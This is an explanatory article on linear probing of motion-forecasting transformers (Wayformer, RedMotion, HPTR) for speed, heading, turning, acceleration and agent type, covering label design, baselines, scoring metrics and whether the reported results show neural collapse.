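# Probing motion-prediction models for speed, heading and agent type

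## What motion-prediction models compute and what probing asks of them

Motion forecasting means predicting where cars, pedestrians, cyclists and other road users will be over the next few seconds. The prediction is based on how they have moved so far and usually also on a map of the road. In a self-driving vehicle, the forecasts go to a planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path. The planner uses them to rule out paths that could end in a collision, as Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*.

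Most recent forecasting models are transformers, neural networks built around attention, a mechanism that lets each element of the input draw information from the others. Between input and forecast, they compute long lists of unlabelled numbers. Probing tests whether those numbers encode properties that people understand. These may be kinematic features, such as speed, acceleration and heading (the direction in which an object moves or faces), or the agent type (vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist).

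Interest in probing these models is mostly practical. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists lack of interpretability among the field's main challenges, because forecasts that nobody can explain reduce safety and trust. Good test scores do not remove this concern. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies (networks that choose a car's actions), then randomly deleted other vehicles from the simulated traffic. This should have made driving easier, but the policies drove worse, which suggests that they depended partly on spurious cues from the surrounding vehicles. A trustworthy readout of a network's internal numbers would help an auditor find such spurious dependencies before deployment. It would also help an engineer work out whether a bad forecast for a cyclist began with the wrong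 agent type, the wrong speed or a misuse of the map. On the road, a monitor could compare the speed represented inside the network with the speed measured by the vehicle's sensors and raise an alarm when the two differ.

### One car through the network

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) probed the forecasting transformers Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR. All three share one overall design, which is easiest to see by following a single car travelling straight ahead at 10 metres per second (36 km/h).

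Before the forecasting model runs, other software detects and tracks the car. In a modular driving system, these upstream perception modules usually supply the position, velocity, heading and type of every agent, according to *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). The model therefore receives a table with one row per time step, and the number of rows depends on the dataset. The two public collections of recorded traffic that matter most here are both sampled ten times a second. Waymo Open Motion gives a model 11 steps of past motion (1.1 seconds) and scores its forecast over the next 8 seconds. Argoverse 2 gives 50 steps (5 seconds) and scores the next 6 seconds. Wagner (2026), in *Interpretable Representation Learning for Motion Forecasting*, puts the two collections at about 574 and 763 hours of driving.

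Wayformer, which Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2022) built at Waymo, shifts and rotates the scene so that the car is at the origin at the present moment, with its heading along a fixed axis. In that frame, the car's Waymo track is a row of eleven points one metre apart, from ten metres behind the origin to the origin. At twice the speed, the points would be two metres apart.

A small network then turns the measurements into a vector. In the original Wayformer this step is

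$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b),$$

where $x$ is the list of measurements, $W$ and $b$ are weights and offsets that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. In the models that Taş and Wagner probed, the resulting vector has 128 numbers, and later layers recompute it. Such a vector is a hidden state: the numbers that a network computes for one input element at one layer. The space of all the vectors that could occur there is the latent space. For the car, each layer of the motion encoder yields 11 hidden states on Waymo data and 50 on Argoverse 2 data, one per time step.

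The map and traffic lights go through a similar conversion. Lanes enter as polylines, which are chains of short line segments with a type attached, and traffic lights enter as positions with a state. Attention layers pass information among the resulting vectors. A decoder then uses learned query vectors to collect information from the motion, map and traffic-light vectors, and a small final network turns the queries into candidate paths with a confidence for each. Each path is a sequence of Gaussian distributions in a top-down view, which give an expected position and a spread around it for every future time step.

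Taş and Wagner set all three models to produce six paths per agent, the number that Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2023) report both benchmarks as requiring. A single path is not enough because the same past can lead to quite different futures. Abdel Madjid and colleagues give the example of a vehicle approaching an intersection in a lane marked both for going straight on and for turning left. Some simple physics-based forecasters predict that the car in the example will keep its speed and heading, which would put it 80 metres further on after 8 seconds. Wagner notes that past motion dominates the early part of a forecast because of physics, while more and more variations become likely further out.

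Training compares the six predicted paths with the one the car took. In Wayformer, it corrects the positions of only the path closest to the true one, and adjusts the confidences to favour that path. Training does not require any of the network's 128 numbers to represent speed.

### Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR

The three models differ mainly in which layer first fuses information about the car's own movement with information about other agents, lanes and lights.

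Wayformer has a deliberately simple design. Nayakanti and colleagues compared several ways of combining the inputs and found that early fusion, in which a single attention encoder processes all input types together, reached state-of-the-art results on the leaderboards of the time. Taş and Wagner used Zhang and colleagues' reimplementation of this early-fusion version.

RedMotion, by Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2023), encodes the modelled agent's past track separately from its surroundings. A second encoder compresses the surrounding lanes and agents, whose number varies from scene to scene, into a fixed number of vectors. The model combines the outputs of the two encoders only afterwards, which is called late fusion.

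*Real-Time Motion Prediction via Heterogeneous Polyline Transformer with Relative Pose Encoding*, by Zhang and colleagues, introduces HPTR. The model describes each lane and agent in its own coordinate frame and adds the relative positions and angles between neighbours. This lets it reuse map vectors from one moment to the next and forecast 64 agents in real time. Taş and Wagner configured HPTR hierarchically, so that the first attention layers process the motion of the modelled agent and other agents, and later layers add information about the environment.

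How a model fuses its inputs determines what a probe can find in its hidden states. The early-fusion Wayformer mixes motion with the other inputs as soon as attention begins, so Taş and Wagner took its hidden states from the three-layer input network before attention, where they depend only on motion data. For RedMotion, they took hidden states after each of the three modules in its separate motion encoder. In all three models, the probes therefore test how the network encodes past motion before the decoder produces the forecast. A high probe score is evidence about the summary of past motion that the decoder receives, but it doesn't show how the decoder uses that summary.

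### What a probe does

The formula above also shows why the coordinates of a hidden state have no ready-made meaning. Each of the 128 numbers starts as a weighted sum of all the measurements, so speed contributes to many of them, and each one mixes speed with position, heading and other measurements. Their order is also arbitrary, since shuffling the coordinates and rearranging the weights of the neighbouring layers to match would leave the forecasts unchanged. Wagner observes that deep networks typically spread a feature over several dimensions. He adds that research on forecasting transformers has concentrated on architecture and accuracy, so how they represent interpretable features has remained largely unknown.

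To probe a forecasting model, a researcher runs it on thousands of recorded road users, stores the hidden states, and uses the recordings to compute a label for each road user, such as slow or fast. A second, much simpler model, the probe, then learns to predict the label from the hidden state. The forecasting model does not change during this training, or at least receives no learning signal from the probe. If the probe also succeeds on road users outside its training data, the hidden states contain enough information to recover the label. Researchers usually make the probe linear, which means it can only compute a weighted sum of the 128 numbers in the hidden state. A more powerful probe could calculate speed from positions preserved in the hidden state, so its success would be weak evidence of how the network arranges the information.

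Forecasting transformers supply only part of the evidence on these questions. Other model families contribute as well:

- Video encoders turn a clip of film into vectors, without any list of tracked objects.
- End-to-end planners go from sensor data to a driving path in one network.
- Driving vision-language models take camera images and answer in text; *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) fits linear probes for speed to several of them and compares the results with their verbal answers.
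- Latent vehicle models compress the dynamics of a vehicle into a small learned state and predict how that state evolves.
- Human-motion diffusion models generate body movements by removing noise step by step.

### Five claims about speed

Many forecasting models take speed and agent type as inputs. Zhang and colleagues feed HPTR the agent's velocity, speed, yaw rate (how fast the heading changes) and acceleration at each past step, along with its size and a code for its type (vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist). *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) lists heading and velocity among its inputs, and *MoCAR* (2026) still takes position, velocity, heading and agent category. The original RedMotion is a partial exception because its trajectory encoder receives the agent type, time step and relative position, so speed is implicit in the spacing of the points. Taş and Wagner, however,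 describe past speed and acceleration as inputs to the models they probed.

Finding speed inside such a network is therefore unsurprising in itself. Even with random weights, 128 weighted sums of a dozen or so measurements would normally retain most of the information in them. Training also encourages HPTR to preserve speed, because it penalises errors in the model's predictions of future speeds, velocities and headings. Finding speed in a video encoder would be more informative, because the encoder receives only pixels and has to compare frames to obtain speed.

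So "the model represents speed" can mean five different things, and each needs its own test.

1. *Speed is decodable.* A stated kind of readout recovers it from the hidden states. In one experiment by Taş and Wagner, a linear probe put the hidden states of a RedMotion model into the right speed class for 94.5 per cent of the Waymo validation data.

2. *Training put it there.* To support this, the same probe has to do worse on the same network with random weights (the untrained reference), or on the raw input. If a probe for speed scores 94 per cent on the trained network and 93 on the random one, training has added next to nothing. Jeon and colleagues adopted the raw-input comparison when they probed for the future positions of nearby vehicles, and reported how far the trained network's score exceeded that baseline.

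3. *It is not a stand-in for something else.* A second quantity that goes along with speed in the data, a confound, may be what the probe reads. Agent type is the obvious candidate. Taş and Wagner give approximate mean speeds of 12 metres per second for vehicles, 7 for cyclists and 1.5 for pedestrians, so a hidden state that held nothing but the agent type would still let a probe separate fast from slow much of the time.

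4. *It has the assumed shape.* The usual assumption is a straight line: going from 5 to 10 metres per second shifts the hidden state along a certain latent direction (a vector in latent space), and going from 10 to 15 shifts it equally far along the same one. A probe that sorts agents into slow and fast cannot confirm this, since the classes could be just as easy to separate along a curve. For heading a straight line is implausible from the start, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are neighbours. Taş and Wagner acknowledge that they assumed a flat latent space and leave possible curvature to later work.

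5. *The model uses it.* Changing the representation of speed has to change the forecast in the way that a change of speed would. Taş and Wagner tested this by adding a control vector, a latent direction running from low to high speed, to the hidden states while the model was making forecasts. With the strength of their refined vector set to −50, predicted speeds fell by roughly half.

Evidence for one of these claims supports the others less than one might expect. A linear probe can recover speed from a layer even if no later computation depends on that layer's output. The model's decoder may also depend on speed in a form that a linear probe misses. Even a successful intervention can be confounded. If the vector added for speed also moves the hidden state from "pedestrian" towards "vehicle", either change could make the forecast motion faster, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

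## Turning speed, heading and agent type into labels

The labelling rule determines what a probe can find. A probe trained on "slow" and "fast" labels learns to reproduce the speed threshold that separates them. If the network groups traffic in some other way, such as by which cars are about to stop, this probe will not reveal it.

### What the recordings supply

In Waymo's dataset, described in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), every road user has a 3D box (centre, heading, length, width and height) and a velocity vector at each time step. Labelling more than seven million tracks by hand would have cost too much, so software drew the boxes after the drive, when it could use the whole recording, including what came after each moment. Its boxes were about as accurate as those of human labellers. The Argoverse 2 tracks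 hold position, velocity and orientation, and Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Argoverse 2* that the tracking behind them is imperfect.

Both datasets supply agent-type labels with their recordings, but they divide road users differently. Waymo's *Motion* page lists three types: vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. Argoverse 2 has ten, five for things that move (vehicle, bus, motorcyclist, cyclist and pedestrian) and five for static objects, including construction cones and riderless bicycles. Argoverse 2 therefore has a separate label for buses, while Waymo can only label them as vehicles, so probes for "agent type" on the two datasets may be solving different classification problems.

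For speed, turning and acceleration the recordings hold measurements but no classes.

### The rules of Taş and Wagner

Taş and Wagner divided each of these quantities into classes, using thresholds they chose based on the distribution of values in the data.

- Speed has four classes. Below 25 km/h is low, 25 to 50 km/h is moderate, above 50 km/h is high, and a negative speed is backwards.
- Turning depends on the sum of the changes in yaw (the angle of the vehicle's body seen from above) from one time step to the next. A total of less than 15 degrees either way is straight. Beyond that, a positive total is right and a negative one left. Objects at rest get a fourth class, stationary.
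- Acceleration depends on the distance covered, divided by the distance that the object would have covered at its initial speed. A ratio below 0.9 is decelerating, above 1.1 is accelerating, and anything between is constant speed.

Speed can be negative only if it is measured along the heading. For a velocity $(v_x, v_y)$ and a heading $\theta$, that speed is $v_x\cos\theta + v_y\sin\theta$, which is negative when a car moves backward.

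The turning rule adds up successive differences in yaw angle, so the result is just the last yaw angle minus the first. A car that changes lanes counts as straight because it ends up with the same heading it started with. A car that follows a bend in the road can get the same label as one that turns off at a junction. Schmidt, Jordan and colleagues (2022) extract manoeuvres such as left turns and lane changes by a method that also considers which lane segments the agent travelled along, which makes it possible to distinguish such cases.

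The length of the track also affects the label. When the rule is applied to the past motion that the model receives, it covers 1.0 second in Waymo (11 samples) and 4.9 seconds in Argoverse 2 (50 samples). To turn 15 degrees in one second at 10 metres per second, a car has to take a tight corner with a radius of about 38 metres. Over 4.9 seconds, a gentle bend with a radius of about 190 metres is enough.

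The acceleration rule has the same dependence. If an object starts at speed $v_0$ and accelerates steadily at a rate $a$ for a time $T$, the ratio is

$$\frac{v_0T + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2}{v_0T} = 1 + \frac{aT}{2v_0},$$

so "accelerating" means $a > 0.2\,v_0/T$. For a car at 10 metres per second, that is 2 m/s² on the Waymo track and about 0.4 m/s² on the Argoverse 2 track. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second needs only 0.3 m/s² on the Waymo track. The ratio also breaks down at a standstill, where the distance at initial speed is zero and the smallest measurement error can decide the class.

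### What guessing the commonest class would score

The classes are far from equal in size. A probe that ignored the hidden state and always named the commonest class would be right as often as that class occurs:

| Label | Waymo | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 62% (low) | 53% (low) |
| Turning | 49% (straight) | 51% (stationary) |
| Acceleration | 65% (constant) | 52% (accelerating) |

A probe must at least beat this majority-class reference. The speed probe on RedMotion reached 94.5 per cent with Waymo data, which should be compared with the 62 per cent reference rather than the 25 per cent chance level that four classes might suggest. The reference is probably high for agent type too, because every Waymo scene contains a vehicle, while 57 per cent contain a pedestrian and 16 per cent a cyclist, according to Ettinger and colleagues.

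These shares don't describe ordinary traffic. Both teams searched their recordings for unusual scenes, and Waymo favoured road users that did not drive straight at constant velocity when it picked which ones a model must predict. The reference therefore has to come from the same road users the probe is tested on.

The share of examples labelled as moving backwards looks too high in Argoverse 2. It is 24 per cent, against 4 per cent in Waymo, and few road users travel in reverse. Measurement error seems a likelier cause than more diverse traffic, which is how Taş and Wagner interpret the differences between the datasets. The measured speed of a parked car fluctuates around zero. Stationary objects make up 51 per cent of Argoverse 2, and if half of them had slightly negative measured speeds, they alone would account for about 25 per cent. The Waymo boxes were refined after the drive, so they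 may fluctuate less. If this is right, a probe for "backwards" on Argoverse 2 mostly learns to recognise tracking noise.

### Whose speed, which heading, and when

"Heading" can mean the direction a vehicle's body faces or the direction it moves. The two are 180 degrees apart when a car reverses, and a parked car has only the first. Software that infers heading from successive positions will still return a heading of motion for a parked car, because a tracking error of 5 centimetres between two samples a tenth of a second apart looks like movement at 0.5 metres per second in a random direction. Such cases are common. In the part of Argoverse 2 that contains camera and lidar data, Wilson and colleagues found only about 28 per cent of vehicles moving faster than 0.5 metres per second.

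Body heading depends in turn on the frame of reference, meaning the origin and axes from which a model measures positions and angles. *DECAMP* (2025), which presents a forecasting model, gives the conversion into the frame of the ego vehicle, the one that carries the sensors. If the ego vehicle is at $(x_0, y_0)$ with heading $\theta$, an agent at $(x, y)$ with heading $\psi$ gets the new values

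$$x' = (x-x_0)\cos\theta + (y-y_0)\sin\theta$$
$$y' = -(x-x_0)\sin\theta + (y-y_0)\cos\theta$$
$$\psi' = \mathrm{wrap}(\psi-\theta),$$

where "wrap" adds or subtracts full turns until the angle lies between −180 and 180 degrees. The turning rule needs the same step. Without it, a car whose yaw goes from 179 to −179 degrees appears to have spun through 358 degrees when it turned by two.

Wayformer and many other forecasting models use the modelled agent as the frame of reference, which fixes its current heading at the unit vector (1, 0) under the convention in *Narrowing the Coordinate-frame Gap in Behavior Prediction Models* (2022). *SHARP* (2026) still expresses each agent's track relative to its latest position and heading. In such a model, the agent's current heading is useless as a label because it is zero for every agent, so a probe that always outputs zero gets a perfect score without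 using any information from the model. The change in heading leading up to the present, which the turning classes capture, still varies, as does the orientation of other agents relative to the modelled one.

These conversions don't change speed, because shifting and rotating a map leaves the distance between any two points on it the same. Speed does change if the frame moves with the ego vehicle. Waymo's coordinates have fixed axes pointing east and north, so its recorded speeds are relative to the road. Suppose the ego vehicle and the car ahead of it both drive at 54 km/h, while a third car approaches at 54 km/h in the opposite lane. Relative to the road, both other cars are in the high class of Taş and Wagner. Relative to the ego vehicle, the car ahead has a speed of zero and the approaching car 108 km/h. A forecasting model receives tracks already placed on a map, so speed relative to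 the road is the natural label. A network that takes the ego vehicle's camera images as input gets motion relative to that vehicle, and has to account for the vehicle's own movement to compute speed relative to the road.

The label also needs to specify a time. *Speed in the Blind Spot* includes a task in which vision-language models propose the ego vehicle's speed three seconds ahead. Repeating the current speed misses the recorded future speed by only 4.1 km/h on average. A probe for future speed can therefore do well by reading the current speed, so its success would be weak evidence that the network encodes a prediction.

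### Classes or numbers

Taş and Wagner label a car at 24.9 km/h low speed and one at 25.1 km/h moderate, though the two speeds are practically identical. A car at 49.9 km/h is also moderate. Papers also set different thresholds. *Speed in the Blind Spot* labels anything under 1.8 km/h stopped, up to 18 km/h slow, and everything above that moderate, so it would label a car at 20 km/h moderate, while Taş and Wagner would label it low.

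A regression probe predicts the number itself, while a classification probe picks a class, which discards all differences within a class and exaggerates those at the boundary. Both can be linear and use the same hidden states. *Speed in the Blind Spot* fits logistic regression for the classes and ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) for km/h. Classes are easy to name, and classification tolerates a nonlinear relation between hidden state and speed. Regression is the stricter test of whether a network represents speed as a quantity.

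Angles need special treatment in regression. Suppose a probe cannot distinguish two groups of cars, one heading at 350 degrees and the other at 10. Ordinary regression minimises squared error, so the probe predicts the average, 180 degrees, when it should predict 0, the opposite direction.

The remedy is to predict the cosine and sine of the angle and compute the angle from them. For 350 degrees they are 0.985 and −0.174, and for 10 degrees they are 0.985 and 0.174. The averages, 0.985 and 0, give a heading of 0 degrees. If the two groups had headings of 0 and 180 degrees, both averages would be zero and the probe would return no heading, which is reasonable when the evidence is evenly split. Some forecasters handle heading in a similar way. *ProphNet* (2023) takes it as a sine and a cosine in its input, and Taş and Wagner trained HPTR with a cosine loss, which treats 359 degrees and 1 degree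 as close together. These choices don't establish whether the hidden states also arrange headings in a circle.

### Scoring a probe

Four measures cover most of the results on probing. Take six road users and a regression probe whose estimates are then sorted into the classes of Taş and Wagner:

| True speed (km/h) | True class | Estimate (km/h) | Estimated class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | low | 6 | low |
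| 10 | low | 11 | low |
| 18 | low | 15 | low |
| 24 | low | 26 | moderate |
| 34 | moderate | 32 | moderate |
| 60 | high | 52 | high |

Accuracy is the share of classes predicted correctly, here five out of six, or 83 per cent. Always answering "low" would give 67 per cent. An error of 2 km/h causes the only wrong class, while the error of 8 km/h on the fastest car does not change its class.

Macro-F1 gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. For each class, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the probe identifies. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. For "low" the precision is 1 and the recall 3/4, so F1 is 0.86; for "moderate" it is 0.67 and for "high" 1. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the three, 0.84. Always answering "low" would reduce it to 0.27. On the Waymo speed classes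 the same strategy gives an accuracy of 62 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 0.19, so macro-F1 is harder to inflate when the data are unbalanced.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, in the original units. The six errors add up to 18 km/h, so the MAE is 3 km/h. The best constant guess under this measure is the median of the true speeds, here 21 km/h, which has an MAE of 14.3 km/h. An MAE on real data is hard to interpret without such a baseline. In *Speed in the Blind Spot*, always guessing 20.2 km/h for the ego vehicle's current speed gives an MAE of 10.5 km/h.

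R² compares the squared errors with the spread of the true values $y_i$ around their mean $\bar{y}$, where $\hat{y}_i$ are the estimates:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2} = 1 - \frac{86}{2022} \approx 0.96.$$

A perfect probe scores 1, one that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Because the spread is in the denominator, R² depends heavily on which agents are in the sample. Taş and Wagner put the standard deviation of pedestrian speeds at about 0.7 metres per second (2.5 km/h), so among pedestrians alone, the same average error of 3 km/h would push R² below zero.

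## Linear probes and what their scores show

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to study image classifiers. The paper starts with the puzzle of what all the layers in a network are for, since by a theorem called the data processing inequality, no layer can hold more information about the input than the layer before it. For example, whether a photograph of the savannah shows a lion is at most one bit of information, and the pixels already contain it.

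Their answer was that the layers rearrange information into a form that the last layer, itself a linear classifier, can use. They compared a picture of a lion shown as a page of hexadecimal code with the same picture shown as an image. The code contains more information, but only the image would warn someone of the lion in time. Probes measure how well a linear classifier can use the information at each layer. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, a probe on the raw input got 99 per cent of the validation images wrong, and a probe on the last block of layers got 31 per cent wrong. The error fell almost continuously in between.

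Those probes predicted the same classes the network had learned to predict. Alain and Bengio noted that researchers could also fit probes to other labels, and motion-forecasting researchers do this.

### The formulas

For classes, the usual probe is softmax regression. It computes one score per class from the hidden state $h$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z = Wh + b, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

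With four speed classes and 128 numbers in $h$, the probe has 512 weights in $W$ and four offsets in $b$. Fitting adjusts them to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p_y$ over all examples, where $p_y$ is the probability the probe gives to the correct class.

Suppose one latent direction held an agent's speed $s$ in km/h. A linear probe could then reproduce the speed classes of Taş and Wagner exactly by scoring backwards as $-0.2s$, low as $0$, moderate as $0.2(s-25)$ and high as $0.2(2s-75)$, because each score is the largest in its own class's range. At 30 km/h the scores are −6, 0, 1 and −3, which give probabilities of 72 per cent for moderate, 27 per cent for low and about 1 per cent for high. This example adds $-\ln 0.72 \approx 0.33$ to the cross-entropy sum if its label is "moderate", and would add 1.33 if the label were "low".

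For speed as a number, the standard choice is ridge regression. It predicts $\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$ and minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - w^\top h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ matters because many coordinates of a hidden state carry nearly the same information. Without it, the probe could put a weight of 1,000 on one coordinate and −1,000 on its near-duplicate, which would amplify the noise in their difference. Ridge regression needs no iterative training. With centred data, the solution is

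$$w = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top y,$$

where each row of $H$ is one hidden state. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, used the same formula to fit new classifiers on top of frozen image networks.

In both cases the researcher stops gradients, the signals used to adjust a model's weights in training, from passing from the probe into the model. Otherwise the forecasting model would learn to make speed easy to read, and the probe would partly measure its own influence. Alain and Bengio point out that fitting a softmax probe is a convex problem, so the fitting can't get stuck in a false optimum. A low score therefore can't result from an unlucky starting point, as it could with a deeper probe.

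### Fitting a probe step by step

1. Choose a layer and a time step. With three modules and 11 time steps, RedMotion offers 33 hidden states for each car in the Waymo data. For current speed, the last time step is the natural choice.

2. Decide whether to pool the time steps. Averaging them keeps the probe small but can destroy their order. If each hidden state held only the speed at its own time step, a car speeding up from 5 to 10 metres per second would have the same average as one slowing down from 10 to 5. Joining the hidden states end to end preserves the order, but the probe then has 1,408 inputs on Waymo and 6,400 on Argoverse 2. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe with too many inputs may simply memorise its training labels.

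3. Standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training data alone. Ridge regression needs this because its penalty falls on the size of the weights. A coordinate with small values needs a large weight to have any effect, so the penalty would suppress it for no good reason.

4. Split the data by scene and not by road user. Cars in one queue have similar speeds, and clips from the same drive may overlap. If some of these cars end up in the training data and others in the test data, the probe can score well by recognising the scene.

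5. Fit the probe on the training scenes, and use a separate set of scenes to choose $\lambda$ or decide when to stop.

6. Test it on scenes that played no part in the earlier steps, and report the majority-class score next to the result.

Taş and Wagner departed from this recipe in one respect, by training their softmax probes alongside the forecasting model instead of after it. They blocked the probes' gradients from reaching the model and tracked the probes' accuracy on the validation data. This takes little extra compute and gives a curve over the whole of training, but the hidden states keep changing while the probe is learning to read them. A rising curve may mean that the hidden states are becoming easier to read, or only that the probe is better trained. The accuracy at any moment may also fall short of that of the best linear probe on the same hidden states. Alain and Bengio avoided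 this difficulty in theory by assuming that each probe is optimal at all times. Refitting the probes on the finished model would remove it in practice.

### The probing results of Taş and Wagner

The experiment has two parts. On Argoverse 2, Taş and Wagner compared RedMotion, Wayformer and HPTR. On Waymo, they compared the three modules of RedMotion's motion encoder. They published most of the results as curves without stating the final values. The ranges covered by the plots still show roughly where the accuracies lie:

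| Label | Argoverse 2, three models | Waymo, RedMotion |
|---|---|---|
| Agent type | 94–100% | 99.8–100% |
| Speed | 70–76% | 91–95% |
| Turning | 75–80% | 70–80% |
| Acceleration | 55–70% | 76–80% |

Agent type scores highest on both datasets. This is the least surprising result, since RedMotion's trajectory encoder receives the agent type as an input and only has to pass it on.

The three models score about the same on Argoverse 2, though Wayformer does slightly better on acceleration and worse on agent type. Wayformer's hidden states come from a small input network without attention, so attention does not seem necessary for these scores. RedMotion's three modules also give similar results, whereas in ResNet-50 the error fell from block to block. Speed is already linearly readable by the end of RedMotion's first module, and the later modules change that little.

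Acceleration is the weakest result. On Waymo, always answering "constant" is right 65 per cent of the time, so even a score of 80 per cent would remove only about two fifths of the errors made that way. The speed probe, at 94.5 per cent, removes 85 per cent of the errors made by always answering "low". For steady acceleration, the label "accelerating" means $a > 0.2\,v_0/T$, which is a linear condition on the acceleration $a$ and the initial speed $v_0$. A linear probe could therefore apply the rule perfectly if the hidden state held both quantities precisely in linear form. Either the hidden state doesn't hold them that way, or the labels are noisy. Noise is plausible, since small errors in position become large errors in acceleration over a track of about one second.

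The Waymo probes for turning reach about 80 per cent early in training, sooner than the Argoverse 2 probes. Taş and Wagner suggest that the shorter Waymo tracks allow fewer kinds of movement, which would make the classes easier to learn.

Track length does not explain the gap in speed-probe scores, however. Taş and Wagner trained another RedMotion model on Argoverse 2 with Waymo's track lengths. Its speed probe reached 75.3 per cent, compared with 94.5 per cent on Waymo.

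The "backwards" class, which is far more common in Argoverse 2, probably accounts for most of this difference. A probe that classified every other agent correctly but never answered "backwards" would score 75.8 per cent on Argoverse 2 and 95.5 per cent on Waymo, both within about a point of the measured accuracies. The match could be a coincidence, and the class shares may differ slightly for the shortened tracks. But the distances that Taş and Wagner report between the average hidden states of their classes also support this explanation. On Argoverse 2, the averages for "backwards" and "stationary" are only 0.026 apart, on a scale where the most distant pair of classes is 1 apart. This fits the suspicion that most "backwards" agents there are parked cars with noisy tracks. If so, the lower score is due more to a bad label than to a worse representation of speed. Accuracy for each class would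 show whether this is right.

### Do the hidden states show neural collapse?

Taş and Wagner interpret their probing results as "neural collapse toward interpretable features". The term comes from research on image classifiers. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, describe the pattern that often appears late in supervised training:

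- The hidden states of each class shrink towards their mean, so the variance within classes vanishes.
- The class means end up equally far from their common centre and from each other.
- The weights of the final classifier line up with the class means.

The final classifier then behaves like a rule that assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

Galanti and colleagues measure the first of these properties with the class-distance normalised variance (CDNV). For two classes with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ (the average squared distance of a hidden state from its class mean), it is

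$$V = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{2\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2}.$$

Collapse means that the average of $V$ over all pairs of classes tends to zero as training goes on.

Taş and Wagner report a CDNV of 0.95 for RedMotion on Waymo and 2.46 on Argoverse 2. Neither is close to zero. At 0.95, a typical hidden state is about as far from the mean of its own class as the two class means are from each other. At 2.46, it is more than one and a half times as far. Galanti and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error of the nearest-mean rule, which is roughly $16V$ for two classes. This limit is below 100 per cent only when $V$ is below 1/16, or about 0.06, so it does not constrain the error at either reported value.

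The reported CDNV values may be wrong. Taş and Wagner obtained 0.95 on Waymo by dividing a within-class variance of 10.68 by a "mean distance norm" of 11.24, but the formula requires the squared distance. If 11.24 is the plain distance, the correct CDNV is 0.08 on Waymo and, by the same calculation, 1.06 on Argoverse 2.

Even a CDNV of 0.08 would not show collapse. Suppose again that the hidden states record speed along a line, with cars spread evenly from 25 to 75 km/h. The moderate class then covers 25 to 50 km/h and the high class 50 to 75. Each has a variance of $25^2/12 \approx 52$, and the means are 25 km/h apart, so the CDNV is $52/625 \approx 0.08$. A linear probe would separate the two classes perfectly, even though they touch and neither has shrunk.

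A probe can also be very accurate at a much higher CDNV, because only the spread along the line between two class means can move a hidden state across the boundary halfway between them. For example, two classes might have means one unit apart, a CDNV of 0.95 and normally distributed hidden states. If the variance is spread evenly over 128 dimensions, the standard deviation along that line is 0.086, the boundary lies 5.8 standard deviations from each mean, and errors almost never occur. If all the variance lies along the line, the error rate is about 30 per cent. Luthra and colleagues therefore use a directional CDNV, which counts only the variance along this line. They found that in image encoders trained without labels, the directional CDNV became small during training even where the ordinary CDNV remained large. Something similar may be true of RedMotion, and measuring it would take little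 extra work.

The distances between class means also vary. On Waymo, with distances scaled so that the largest is 1, the means for moderate and high speed are 0.23 apart, while those for moderate speed and backwards motion are 0.99 apart.

It would be odd for a good forecasting model to collapse its speed classes. An image classifier can treat all pictures of lions alike without losing accuracy, but a forecasting model needs the differences in speed within a class. Cars at 30 and 45 km/h are both "moderate", but at constant speed from the same point they end up 33 metres apart after 8 seconds. If their hidden states were the same, the decoder would need to get the difference from another source, or its forecast would be poor for at least one of them.

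Two weaker versions of the idea fit these models somewhat better. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) describes a form of collapse that requires only that the nearest-mean rule classify accurately. Taş and Wagner lean towards this reading, since they cite earlier work by Ben-Shaul and colleagues in which linear probes and the nearest-mean rule had consistent accuracies, but they did not report the rule's accuracy on their own models. The rule is a linear classifier, so the best linear probe is at least as accurate and may be much more accurate.

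The other version concerns regression, which is closer to what forecasting models do. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, found that the last hidden layer of regression networks collapses to a subspace with as many dimensions as the target. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) extends the idea to earlier layers and predicts that the target can be read linearly from every collapsed layer. A forecasting model's target, however, is the future path, not the speed class. At ten samples a second, 8 seconds of future path contain 160 coordinates. A hidden state of 128 numbers already has fewer dimensions than that, so it would meet the condition on dimensions without collapsing.

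Taş and Wagner also checked for representation collapse, a failure in which a network gives nearly the same hidden state for every input. They scaled all hidden states to length 1 and measured how much each coordinate varied. RedMotion and HPTR came close to $1/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.09$, the value that indicates varied hidden states, and Wayformer fell below it. This rules out representation collapse in RedMotion and HPTR, but it is not evidence that their hidden states form clusters.

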